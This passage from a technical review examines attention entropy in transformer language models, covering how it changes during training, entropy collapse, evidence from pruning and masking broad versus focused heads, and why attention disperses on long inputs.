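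Chen and colleagues measured attention entropy throughout the training of a Llama-style model with about 573 million parameters and 16 layers of 16 heads. They trained it on 20 billion tokens of web text in 5,035 steps. Entropy generally fell, most clearly early on. During the early part of training, they recorded each layer's entropy every 250 steps, or about every billion tokens. The order of the layers from broad to focused changed little between recordings, so the model seems to develop the rough shape of its entropy profile early, while entropy is still falling.

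The first layer was an exception, with the normalised entropy of all its heads staying close to 1 throughout. If the logits were roughly normal, a value of 0.99 would mean their standard deviation was only about 0.4. These heads barely distinguished between tokens, so each one's output was close to a running average of the text.

The first layers of finished models are less uniform, as in Qwen3-0.6B, where the heads are mixed. Qwen3 was trained on about 1,800 times as much text as the small model, so the small model's first layer might have become more varied with further training. But the two models also differ in design, and a single run can't separate the effect of design from that of training length.

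Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied a much longer run, using saved copies of OLMo 1B from different points in its training on roughly 3 trillion tokens. OLMo 1B is an open language model with about a billion parameters. For each copy, they computed attention entropy on the same 2,000 texts, averaged it over tokens and heads, and added up the layers. The total fell sharply at first and then more slowly, and it was still falling late in training. Because every copy was given the same texts, changes in text length can't have caused the fall. Both studies found that entropy falls during training and falls quickly at the start, although this run used about 150 times as much training text.

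Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learns to focus on tokens that matter in context. This is plausible but untested. Total entropy would also fall if an attention sink grew, or if heads learned to attend to the previous token regardless of what it is. A sum over layers can't show which of these happened, or in which layers.

The study's title refers to knowledge entropy, a separate measure of how evenly a model draws on the vectors stored in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Knowledge entropy also fell, and later copies of the model were worse at learning new facts. When Kim and colleagues trained copies further on medical abstracts, the score for acquiring new facts was 25.2% for a copy from early in training and 18.8% for the final one, while forgetting of older knowledge rose from 10.5% to 19.5%. Making neglected feed-forward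 vectors more active improved learning and reduced forgetting. That experiment did not change attention, so it provides no evidence that focused attention makes a model worse at learning.

### When heads become different from each other

Chen and colleagues also tracked how much entropy varied between the heads of each layer. In deep layers the variance rose quickly and then declined, while in shallow layers it rose slowly throughout training. They use this variance to measure how far heads have specialised, and conclude that deep layers mature before shallow ones.

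The variance depends heavily on the average, however. Normalised entropy lies between 0 and 1, so the square of any head's value is at most the value itself. If a layer's average is *m*, the average of the squares is therefore at most *m*, and

$$\text{variance} = \text{average of squares} - m^2 \;\le\; m(1-m)$$

The variance in entropy across a layer's heads can be at most 0.25 when their average entropy is 0.5, but only 0.09 when the average is 0.9 or 0.1. A layer therefore can't have much variance when all its heads are still near 1, as in the first layer of the small model, or when nearly all have become focused. If 16 heads switch one after another from an entropy of 1 to 0.05, the variance starts at zero, peaks at 0.23 when half have switched, and returns to zero.

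We would therefore expect the variance to rise quickly and then decline if deep layers simply went from broad to focused attention sooner than shallow ones. That would be a real difference between layers, but it isn't the same as specialisation. A head that attends to the previous token and a head that finds earlier copies of a phrase can both have entropies near zero, so the difference in what they do adds nothing to the variance.

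*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies specialisation using a complexity score instead of entropy. The score is roughly the amount of information needed to set a head's weights well enough to keep the loss low. The researchers estimated it for each head at many points while training a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The heads' scores were similar at first and then diverged. Grouping the heads by the shapes of their score curves reproduced the groups the researchers got by sorting them by function, such as attending to the previous token, continuing repeated phrases or memorising common word sequences.

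This is better evidence of specialisation than a difference in entropy, because Wang and colleagues identified the functions separately. It also shows that heads can change roles. Some heads helped to predict simple word sequences earlier in training but ended up attending to the previous token or continuing repeated phrases. A head's entropy early in training may therefore reflect a role that it later loses. However, the model is tiny, and the study doesn't test whether the heads' entropies diverge at the same time as their complexity scores.

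### Entropy collapse

Sometimes attention sharpens so much that training becomes unstable. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023), Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues called this "entropy collapse". They tracked the entropy of attention heads while training models for images, translation, speech and text, and found that very low entropy coincided with a loss that oscillated or diverged.

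The link to the size of the model's weights follows from softmax. Let Δ be the logit spread, the difference between the largest and the smallest logit for one query token. The top token's weight is greatest when all the other tokens share the lowest logit, so it can't exceed $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+n-1)$. Since entropy is at least the logarithm of one over the largest weight,

$$H \ge \ln\left(1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

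With 128 tokens, this lower limit is 3.9 nats for a spread of 1, 0.62 for 5 and 0.006 for 10. The limit shrinks exponentially once the spread is large. The spread can grow quickly because a logit is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples every logit.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar limit in terms of the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They divided each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplied the result by a learned number, which kept entropy from collapsing and made training more stable.

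Large logits cause both low entropy and instability, because they make attention sensitive to small updates. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 3.8, and a training step lowers the first by 5% and raises the second by 5%. The first token's share of their combined weight goes from 0.55 to 0.45. If the logits are 40 and 38, the same relative change takes its share from 0.88 to 0.13. The head's output then jumps from mostly one value vector to mostly the other, which changes the input to all later layers. A different problem arises when one token has nearly all the weight. The derivative of a weight α with respect to its own logit is α(1 − α), which is only 0.001 for a weight of 0.999, so the head gets very little gradient that could move its attention elsewhere.

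*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) traces entropy collapse to the sensitivity of softmax to the variance of the logits. In the approximation above, entropy falls by half the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the loss of entropy. Hong and Lee found that forms of attention that control the variance, or respond less to it, avoided collapse and trained more stably. This supports the view that runaway logits matter more than low entropy itself. Dividing logits by $\sqrt{d}$, as transformers have done since 2017, controls the variance only at the start of training, because it doesn't stop the queries and keys from growing later.

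### How collapse differs from useful focusing

OLMo's attention entropy fell throughout its successful training run, as its predictions became more certain. Some heads in finished models, such as the rigid heads in Llama-3.1-8B and the strongest sink heads, are as sharp as any collapsed head. Therefore, no threshold on a single head's entropy can identify collapse.

In ordinary training, attention entropy falls quickly at first and then slowly, the loss keeps improving, and some heads stay broad. In entropy collapse, entropy becomes very low, the logits grow, and the loss stops improving or starts to swing. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record the loss along with each head's entropy and logit spread, since a layer's average can look normal while a few of its heads have collapsed.

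Sudden changes in entropy aren't a reliable sign of failure. Chen and colleagues developed a training method that runs a few of the heads with the broadest attention in a layer more than once, and adds these repetitions to more layers as training continues. When they started with shallow layers and moved deeper, the entropy of many heads jumped abruptly, most of all in layer 6. When they started with deep layers, it changed smoothly. They interpret the jumps as severe instability, but the model with the jumps still averaged 42.75% on four benchmarks, compared with 42.10% for an ordinary model and 43.49% for the model whose entropy changed smoothly. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be noise, but the jumps didn't stop the model from learning.

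## Whether focused or broad heads matter more

If low entropy marked the heads that a model relies on, engineers could shrink a model by removing its broad heads. Researchers can test this by measuring how much worse a model gets when they mask heads, which temporarily sets their output to zero, or prune them, which removes them permanently. The results so far conflict. In translation models from 2019, sharply focused heads were among the last that pruning removed, but in Qwen3-0.6B, masking four broad heads ruined the model's performance on mathematics. These experiments also differ in depth, task and the number of heads removed, and those differences may explain more than entropy does.

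### Which heads survive in translation models

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder has 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. They first computed each head's confidence, which is the average of its largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol.

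They then estimated how much each head contributes to the translation, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the word the model is about to produce and passes this score back through the network. Each unit *z* hands its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its value:

$$r_u = \sum_z \frac{W_{uz}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'z}\,u'}\; r_z$$

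Here *u* is the value of a unit and $W_{uz}$ is the weight of its connection to *z*. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the summed relevance of the entries of its output, divided by its layer's total and averaged over all the words the model generates on a test set. Because it is a share of the layer's total, it can be used to rank heads within a layer but not to compare one layer with another.

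In every layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest, and relevance agreed reasonably well with confidence. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

Voita and colleagues identified three roles by reading the attention maps of the most relevant heads. One is the positional head, which gives its largest weight to the same neighbour, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time. These heads are very focused, with an average largest weight above 0.8 in every language pair. Their average entropy is therefore below about 1.1 nats in a 24-token sentence, the average length in one of the datasets.

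A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a grammatically related word clearly more often than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time on news-style text, compared with 41% for the rule. For adjectives and their nouns, the best heads barely beat the rule in one direction (74% against 72%), because the two words are usually next to each other.

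The third role, attending to rare words, belongs to the low-confidence head in the first layer, so one of the most important heads in the encoder is fairly broad. In film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in the sentence in 66% of cases, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences containing only very common words. All four models trained in the study had a head like this.

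### Pruning with gates

To test whether the other heads matter, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. Ideally the training loss would include a penalty for the number of open gates, known as the $L_0$ norm. But that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate a random number between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1, and penalised the expected number of gates that are not 0:

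$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

These probabilities change smoothly as the model learns. A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed.

They started from a fully trained English–Russian model and continued training the encoder and the gates, with the decoder frozen so that it couldn't compensate for the pruned heads. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On the news-style data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by 0.15. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

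Pruning removed the specialised heads last. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every role, including attention to rare words. With fewer, some heads served more than one role, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

This is good evidence that positional and syntactic heads are useful, but it only indirectly suggests that low-entropy heads matter more. Voita and colleagues sorted the remaining heads by role, not by confidence or entropy, and the rare-word head remained after almost two thirds of the heads were cut, despite its low confidence. The encoder also kept learning while the gates closed, so another head may have learned to do something useful that a pruned head had been doing. Models trained from scratch with the same small number of heads did somewhat worse than the pruned ones (28.41 BLEU against 28.90 for the smallest news model), so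 the extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished model can work without them.

### Importance from gradients

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. They used a larger English–French translation model, with 6 layers of 16 heads in the encoder, and a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Masking one encoder head at a time changed the translation score significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of those changes were increases. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU from a base of 36.05.

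A test of single heads can miss redundancy. If two heads do the same job, masking either one costs nothing, but masking both may cost a lot. Trying every combination of heads is impossible, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by a score that takes only one forward and one backward pass per example. They multiplied each head's output $o_h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the loss *L* is to it:

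$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|o_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, since the head enters the model as $\xi_h o_h$. The score estimates how much the loss would change if $\xi_h$ went from 1 to 0, assuming the loss changes at a constant rate. The absolute value is taken so that examples where the head helps don't cancel those where it hurts.

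Pruning the lowest-scoring heads first removed about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss in performance. Pruning more caused a sharp drop. Heads that mattered on one dataset also tended to matter on another, with a correlation above 0.5, so a head's importance isn't only due to the choice of test set.

Michel and colleagues did not measure entropy, but their score is connected with it through the head's output. Suppose the value vectors all have length *v*, and any two of them have a cosine of *c*. The output then has length

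$$\lVert o_h \rVert = v\,\sqrt{c + (1-c)\sum_j \alpha_j^2}$$

The output's length is *v* for a head with all its weight on one token. For a head that attends evenly to many tokens, it is close to $v\sqrt{c}$, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. With *c* = 0.2, roughly the figure for ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, a very broad head's output is 45% as long as a focused head's. All else equal, heads that focus on ordinary tokens therefore score higher on gradient importance, while heads that focus on an attention sink score lower because the sink's value vector is short.

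### Entropy as a pruning criterion

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, argue that gradient importance overlooks how a head distributes its attention, since heads with very different weights can produce similar outputs. They rescale importance and entropy so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the heads, and combine them:

$$S_h = a\,\hat{I}_h + (1-a)\,(1-\hat{H}_h)$$

The heads with the lowest $S_h$ are removed first. A broad head therefore needs higher importance than a focused head to be kept. The mixing weight *a* lies between 0 and 1.

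The pruning experiment used BERT-base models fine-tuned for the eight tasks of GLUE, a collection of short language tests that includes judging grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. The table gives average scores after pruning 10%, 30% and 50% of the 144 heads. The unpruned average is 86.8.

| Order of removal | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Most focused heads first | 86.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
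| Lowest importance first | 86.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Lowest combined score first | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.4 |

The evidence that focused heads matter more depends heavily on the task and the share of heads removed. On average, removing the most focused heads first is worse than removing heads at random at 30% and 50%, but slightly better at 10%. Even at 50%, it is better on five of the eight tasks, including sentiment (82.9 against 78.7) and one of the paraphrase tests (76.2 against 66.3). The other three tasks pull its average below random. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored exactly 50.0 at both 30% and 50%, so the model had probably stopped telling the sentences apart.

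There is also some doubt about whether this baseline removes focused or broad heads first. Choi and colleagues score heads by "attention deficit", which is one minus the normalised entropy and also the second term of their combined score. For the other scores in the comparison, they remove the heads with the lowest values first, and doing the same with the deficit would remove the broadest heads first. But they state explicitly that they remove the heads with the smallest entropy first, and the table above follows that description. If the description were wrong, the same numbers would be evidence that broad heads matter more. Testing both removal orders would have resolved the doubt.

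Combining entropy with importance helps on some tasks, but most of the gain comes from a few of them. At 50% pruning, the combination averaged 80.5 over five random seeds and importance alone averaged 78.6, with grammar and sentiment accounting for about 95% of the difference. At 40% there was no difference on average, and at 20% the combination was slightly worse. Choi and colleagues also tuned *a* separately for each task and pruning level, while importance alone has nothing to tune. With *a* close to 1, the combination is practically the same as importance, so tuning can nearly remove entropy wherever it doesn't help.

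Choi and colleagues interpret the gain as a benefit of keeping focused heads, but it may instead come from spreading the removals across layers. Their maps of the pruned heads show that, on CoLA, pruning by importance alone removed heads mainly from BERT's lower layers, while combining importance with entropy spread the removals over lower, middle and upper layers. At 50% pruning on this task, importance alone scored 59.5, random removal 61.0, and the combination 68.5. Removing so many heads from the lower layers may have hurt performance, and any rule that spread the removals more evenly might have done as well as the combination. Choi and colleagues could check this by replacing the entropy term with random numbers, or by pruning the same share of every layer.

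The correlation between importance and entropy across BERT's heads ranged from −0.17 to 0.29, depending on the task, so entropy accounts for at most about 8% of the variance in importance. In LLaMA-2-7B the correlations were between −0.13 and −0.17. Broad attention affects the length of a head's output, but evidently not enough to make focused heads important in general. Combining the two measures for pruning raised LLaMA-2-7B's average on three multiple-choice benchmarks from 51.1 to 52.0 at 10% pruning and from 39.5 to 40.3 at 50%, but at 50% it was slightly worse on two of the three.

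Choi and colleagues also prove that removing focused heads raises an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss more than removing broad ones does. That makes their score plausible, but a higher upper bound doesn't mean the loss itself is higher.

### Removing the broadest heads from image models

Mao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Map Guided Transformer Pruning for Edge Device*, used entropy alone to choose which heads to remove from image transformers that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. They removed the broadest heads, reasoning that since attention sharpens during training, a head whose attention is still broad has learned little.

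Removing 25% of the heads barely changed accuracy. The share of searches that ranked the right person first stayed at 95.0% on an ordinary dataset and went from 68.3% to 68.5% on one where objects partly hide the people. With 40% of the heads removed, the shares fell to 94.5% and 66.3%.

These results show that a model can lose many broad heads, but not that broad heads matter less than others. Mao and colleagues retrained the pruned models for 30 epochs with the original model as a teacher, and they did not test removing random or focused heads. After that much retraining, many other choices of which 25% of heads to remove might have worked too. Entropy also worked best with a correction for depth, which lowered the scores of deeper heads so that more of them would be removed. Accuracy rose with the size of this correction up to a point. A head can also learn to attend broadly. In their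 models, the deep layers stayed broader than the shallow ones even after training, which they attribute to deep layers learning to use the whole image.

### Masking broad heads in Qwen3

The strongest evidence that broad heads matter more comes from Chen and colleagues. In separate runs of Qwen3-0.6B, they masked the four heads that were broad on all 11 benchmarks, the three that were focused on all 11, and four random sets of heads. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. In the table, 1-7 means layer 1, head 7. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and NarrativeQA of questions about long stories. The retrieval task is to find a planted item in a long text.

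| Masked heads | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | NarrativeQA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 32 | 50.5 | 13.7 | 81 |
| Broad: 1-1, 1-7, 1-12, 2-6 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 11.0 | 69 |
| Focused: 4-9, 25-2, 28-4 | 25 | 29 | 46 | 14.2 | 80 |
| Random: 4-1, 4-5, 4-12, 21-8 | 20 | 37 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 83 |
| Random: 2-5, 2-6, 2-8, 10-4 | 24 | 32 | 47 | 12.2 | 72 |
| Random: 1-9, 4-8, 21-8 | 25 | 32 | 46 | 12.6 | 74 |
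| Random: 2-5, 10-15, 23-12 | 23 | 27 | 50.5 | 14.5 | 84 |

Masking less than 1% of the model's 448 heads cut its mathematics score by about four fifths, which is far too much to be chance. The smaller differences may be chance. If the scores come from 100 questions per task, as the entropy measurements do, a score of 32 has a standard error of almost 5 points. Masking the focused heads lowered scores about as much as masking a random set, and on retrieval, masking the broad heads lowered the score only slightly more than masking two of the random sets did.

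Chen and colleagues conclude that high-entropy heads are hubs that collect information for reasoning. This fits the scattered, apparently relevant tokens that these heads attend to, but the masked model's MMLU score suggests a more general failure. It scored 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had lost only its ability to combine evidence should still score about 25%, so the masked model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

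### The controls for depth

Three of the four broad heads are in the first layer and the fourth is in the second. Their output feeds into every later layer, so an error there can grow as it passes through the model. Two of the three focused heads are in layers 25 and 28 of 28, where an error has few or no later layers to affect. Comparing broad heads with focused ones therefore also compares early heads with mostly late ones.

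The random sets do little to separate the two. Chen and colleagues say that two of them match the broad set in layer and head count. Like the broad set, these two take three heads from one layer and one from another, but they don't use the same layers. Only one of the 14 places in the four random sets goes to a first-layer head, 1-9, and no control removes several first-layer heads at once.

The random control sets were supposed to exclude all the broad and focused heads, but the second one includes a broad head, 2-6. Masking 2-6 together with two other heads in layer 2 and one in layer 10 left GSM8K at 32 and MMLU at 47, so being consistently broad is not enough to make a head critical. Most of the damage must come from the three first-layer heads, either by themselves or in combination with 2-6.

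The first layer may be unusual in other models too. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the first encoder layer of their translation model, the model lost 1.31 BLEU. Doing the same in any other encoder layer lost at most 0.36. But in their BERT model, any one layer could be reduced to a single head without a significant loss. In Voita and colleagues' models, the rare-word head, which is both broad and highly relevant, is in the first layer.

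In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared broad and focused heads within a single layer of their 573-million-parameter model. They repeated either the two broadest or the two most focused heads, which adds computation instead of removing heads. Without any repetition, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.973.

| Layer | Two broadest heads repeated | Two most focused heads repeated |
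|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.452 | 23.502 |
| 8 | 23.487 | 23.505 |
| 16 | 23.503 | 23.797 |

Repeating broad heads helped more than repeating focused heads in all three layers, but in layers 2 and 8 repeating focused heads gave at least 90% as much improvement. The gap is clear only in the last layer, and each figure comes from a single training run. The results also concern the benefit of running a head twice, which is different from whether the model can do without that head.

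### Retrieval with only the most focused heads

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) studied hybrid models, in which most layers use a recurrent mechanism that carries a running summary of the text, and only some use attention. At each step they computed every head's entropy, kept the *k* most focused heads in each attention layer and set the others to zero. The main test was to find one sentence planted in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays.

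Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 32 heads per attention layer, still found the sentence almost every time with only five heads, but never found it with attention removed entirely. Its MMLU score fell by about 6 points with five heads and by about 42 with no attention.

It makes sense that retrieval would depend on focused heads. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 4,096 tokens gives each of them about 0.02%, so the planted sentence would hardly affect its output. But Michalak and Abreu chose which heads to keep again at every step, so a head that was usually broad would stay in use whenever it focused on the planted sentence. Their result supports keeping heads that are focused at the moment of retrieval, which is different from keeping a fixed set of heads with low average entropy.

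Michalak and Abreu did not compare the five most focused heads with five random heads or the five broadest, so other heads might have done nearly as well. On GLUE, the model with its five most focused heads scored 2 to 3 points lower than the model with no attention. They take this as a sign that their entropy rule is not the best way to choose heads.

Another of their results suggests that broad heads are useful while a model reads. RecurrentGemma-2B has ten heads per attention layer. When they removed its broad heads only while it wrote the answer, retrieval held up until one head per layer was left. When they also removed them while it read the text, accuracy dropped almost at once to 20%, from about 50% for the intact model. Removing heads during reading changes the keys and values that the model stores and uses throughout its answer. Jamba's accuracy did not drop this way, but Jamba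 also ran without stored keys and values, so it's hard to say how much the effect depends on the heads themselves.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could come from attention sinks. Suppose an encoder head gives 95% of its weight to the end-of-sentence symbol of a 24-token sentence. Its entropy is at most 0.36 nats, which makes it very focused. Voita and colleagues exclude that symbol when they measure confidence, so by their measure the head's confidence is at most 0.05. Their confident heads are therefore heads that focus on actual words. Ranking by ordinary entropy groups those heads with sink heads like this one, which may add almost nothing to the model.

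This could explain why the focused heads of Qwen3 were so easy to remove, since Chen and colleagues say these heads mostly behave like sinks. It could also explain why removing focused heads first did little harm in BERT at 10% of heads removed and much more at 30%. The first heads removed may have attended to separators, and later ones to particular words. This is a guess, because Choi and colleagues did not report which heads this baseline removed.

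The number of heads removed also matters because it changes what an experiment tests. Chen and colleagues removed four heads out of 448, which tests whether any of those four was indispensable. Choi and colleagues removed up to 72 out of 144, and with half the heads gone, the result depends on whether the remaining ones can still perform every function between them. A model could have a few critical broad heads in its first layer and still rely mostly on focused heads elsewhere. Voita and colleagues removed an even larger share of the encoder's heads, but the remaining heads had time to adapt.

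The tasks also differ. Choi and colleagues tested their method on eight GLUE tasks, one of which is sentiment classification, and on larger models and image tasks, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to object that they tested it only on simple sentiment classification. A stronger objection is that most GLUE tasks need a single decision about one or two sentences, while a mathematics problem needs many correct steps in a row. If damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 90%, the chance of getting ten in a row right falls from 82% to 35%. The same damage would look small on GLUE and severe on GSM8K. In the Qwen3 experiment, masking broad heads hurt mathematics far more than retrieval, which fits with retrieval depending on other, more focused heads.

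On present evidence, a head's entropy is a poor predictor of whether a model needs it. Focus on actual words is a better sign of usefulness than low entropy in general, at least in translation encoders. In those encoders, relevance and confidence agreed within layers, so depth can't explain the agreement. The Qwen3 result shows that some broad heads are critical, but not that their breadth makes them so.

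### A test that would decide

The simplest missing control is to mask other heads in the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B, three at a time. Apart from heads 1, 7 and 12, this layer has 13 heads, which form 286 sets of three. Running 99 of these sets on GSM8K would be enough. If all 99 did less damage than masking the broad heads, an ordinary set of three would have had a 1 in 100 chance of producing that result. If many of them also brought the score down to about 7, the layer would be the important factor.

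Even if removing broad heads hurts the model more than removing focused ones, the model may not need their attention patterns. A head that attends almost evenly adds nearly the same vector to every input, and later layers may rely on that vector, which is lost when the head's output is set to zero. Researchers should therefore also test replacing the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant part and removes only what depends on the input. If performance recovers, the model needed the constant vector rather than the information the head gathers.

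To settle the question for more than one layer, researchers would have to repeat the comparison throughout the model, using equal numbers of broad and focused heads from the same layer. They would need to group sink heads separately, for example by splitting each head's entropy into the sink's share and the entropy of the rest. Masking one, two and then three heads would show whether broad heads can compensate for each other. Researchers should test both retrieval and multi-step problems without retraining the model, so that the remaining heads can't learn to replace the masked ones.

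## What happens on longer inputs

A longer text alone can make attention more diffuse. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so each added token reduces the weight left for the others, and a head stays focused only if its top logits are far enough above the rest. This gap must grow with the number of tokens, so we can calculate when a head must lose its focus. It is harder to tell whether this loss causes the errors models make on long inputs or only accompanies them.

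### How the logit spread limits sharpness

Let Δ again be the logit spread, the difference between the largest and the smallest logit for one query token. Each of the *n* terms in the softmax sum is at least $e^{z_{\min}}$, so for any token *k*

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}} \le \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{n\,e^{z_{\min}}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{n}$$

Entropy is at least the logarithm of one over the largest weight, and therefore

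$$H \ge \ln n - \Delta$$

The entropy can never be more than Δ nats below its maximum, ln *n*. If the spread stays the same as the text grows, this lower limit rises as fast as the maximum.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) measured the spread in two of Google's open Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82.

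The exact limit on a single weight is $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+n-1)$, the formula used above for entropy collapse. The table applies it to Gemma 2B, assuming the spread does not change with length.

| Spread in Gemma 2B | Largest possible weight, 16 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Length at which it falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (narrowest) | 39% | 0.2% | 0.008% | 11 tokens |
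| 5.69 (average) | 95% | 7% | 0.2% | 297 tokens |
| 14.78 (widest) | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% | 2.6 million tokens |

Length affects some heads much more than others. A head with the average spread can pick out one token among 16 but not one among 4,000, while the head with the widest spread can do both. A rise in a model's average entropy may therefore come entirely from heads with narrow spreads, while the heads that pick out single tokens stay equally sharp.

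A sink head that gives 80% of its weight to the first of 4,000 tokens also needs a spread of at least 9.7. The rigid heads that Xu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, with entropies below 0.00001, would need a spread of about 23 at that length.

The limit ln *n* − Δ is also rather loose. For the average spread and 4,000 tokens, it is 2.60 nats, which would require about 14 tokens to receive 7% of the attention each and the rest to receive none. Softmax can't produce this distribution because it gives every token some weight. The lowest entropy it can reach is 5.33 nats, when about 64 tokens share the top logit. So a head with the average spread has an effective support of at least 206 tokens on a text of this length.

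The limit applies to the weight on a single token, not the total weight on a group. If 1% of the tokens have the top logit and all others have the lowest, with a spread of 5.69, that 1% gets 75% of the weight, however long the text is. A head that attends to a certain kind of word can still do so on longer texts, though its entropy rises because there are more such words.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that normalised entropy approaches 1 as the text grows if the logits stay within fixed bounds. This follows from dividing the limit above by ln *n*. They describe the result as attention approaching an even distribution, but the head in the last example also approaches a normalised entropy of 1. At a million tokens the head's normalised entropy is 0.79, but the head still gives three quarters of its weight to 1% of the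 text.

### The dispersion theorem

So far the bounded spread has been an assumption. Veličković and colleagues prove that it holds for a large class of transformers, under these conditions:

- every input token comes from a finite vocabulary;
- the model has a fixed number of layers, and each one either applies a continuous function to every token separately or mixes tokens by softmax attention;
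- the temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax, is fixed and above zero.

The theorem then establishes dispersion, which means that for any threshold ε, however small, there is a text length at which every attention weight in a head that sees the whole text is below ε.

The proof starts from a finite set of input vectors, which fits inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous function maps such a region to another closed, bounded region. An attention layer takes weighted averages, which can't lie outside the smallest convex region containing the averaged points. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still lie in regions whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Their dot products are bounded, so the spread has some fixed maximum Δ. With temperature θ, every weight is below ε once *n* exceeds $e^{\Delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$.

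The theorem does not apply to heads with a limited window, because a head with a 512-token window attends to at most 512 tokens, however long the text is. It also does not apply to models that subtract from each logit a penalty proportional to distance, because their logits have no lower bound.

The theorem doesn't give a length at which a real model fails. Based on the figures for Gemma 2B, that length could be a few hundred tokens for one head and millions for another.

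Veličković and colleagues also prove that dispersion causes errors in a simple case, where a classifier with one attention head must name the highest-ranked item in a set. Suppose the set has one high item and *n* − 1 copies of a lower one. Once the weight on the high item is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, the head's output is the same as for a set with only the lower item, so the classifier must get one of the two sets wrong. The argument applies to decisions that depend on a single token, and does not show that a head fails when the evidence it needs grows with the text.

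### Finding the largest item

To see dispersion in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random value between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the model had to name the class of the item with the largest value. They then tested it on sets of up to 16,384 items. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, with and without a correction described below. Guessing would score 10%.

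| Number of items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The head put nearly all its attention weight on the right item when sets were the size used in training, but spread the weight more and more evenly as sets grew larger.

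As the number of items grows, attention disperses and the largest values also get closer together. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the largest and the second largest is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and less than 0.001 for 1,024. On longer inputs, a model would have to tell much closer values apart even if its attention were perfectly sharp.

The correction, called adaptive temperature, sharpens attention without changing the model's parameters. It computes the entropy of the head's weights, chooses a lower temperature for higher entropies, and applies softmax again. Accuracy improved, and the gains were statistically significant from 64 items upwards. But the largest gain was 3.9 points, at 1,024 items, where accuracy had fallen by 44.8 points. This small recovery suggests that dispersion was not the main cause of the errors, or that the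 correction did not remove it.

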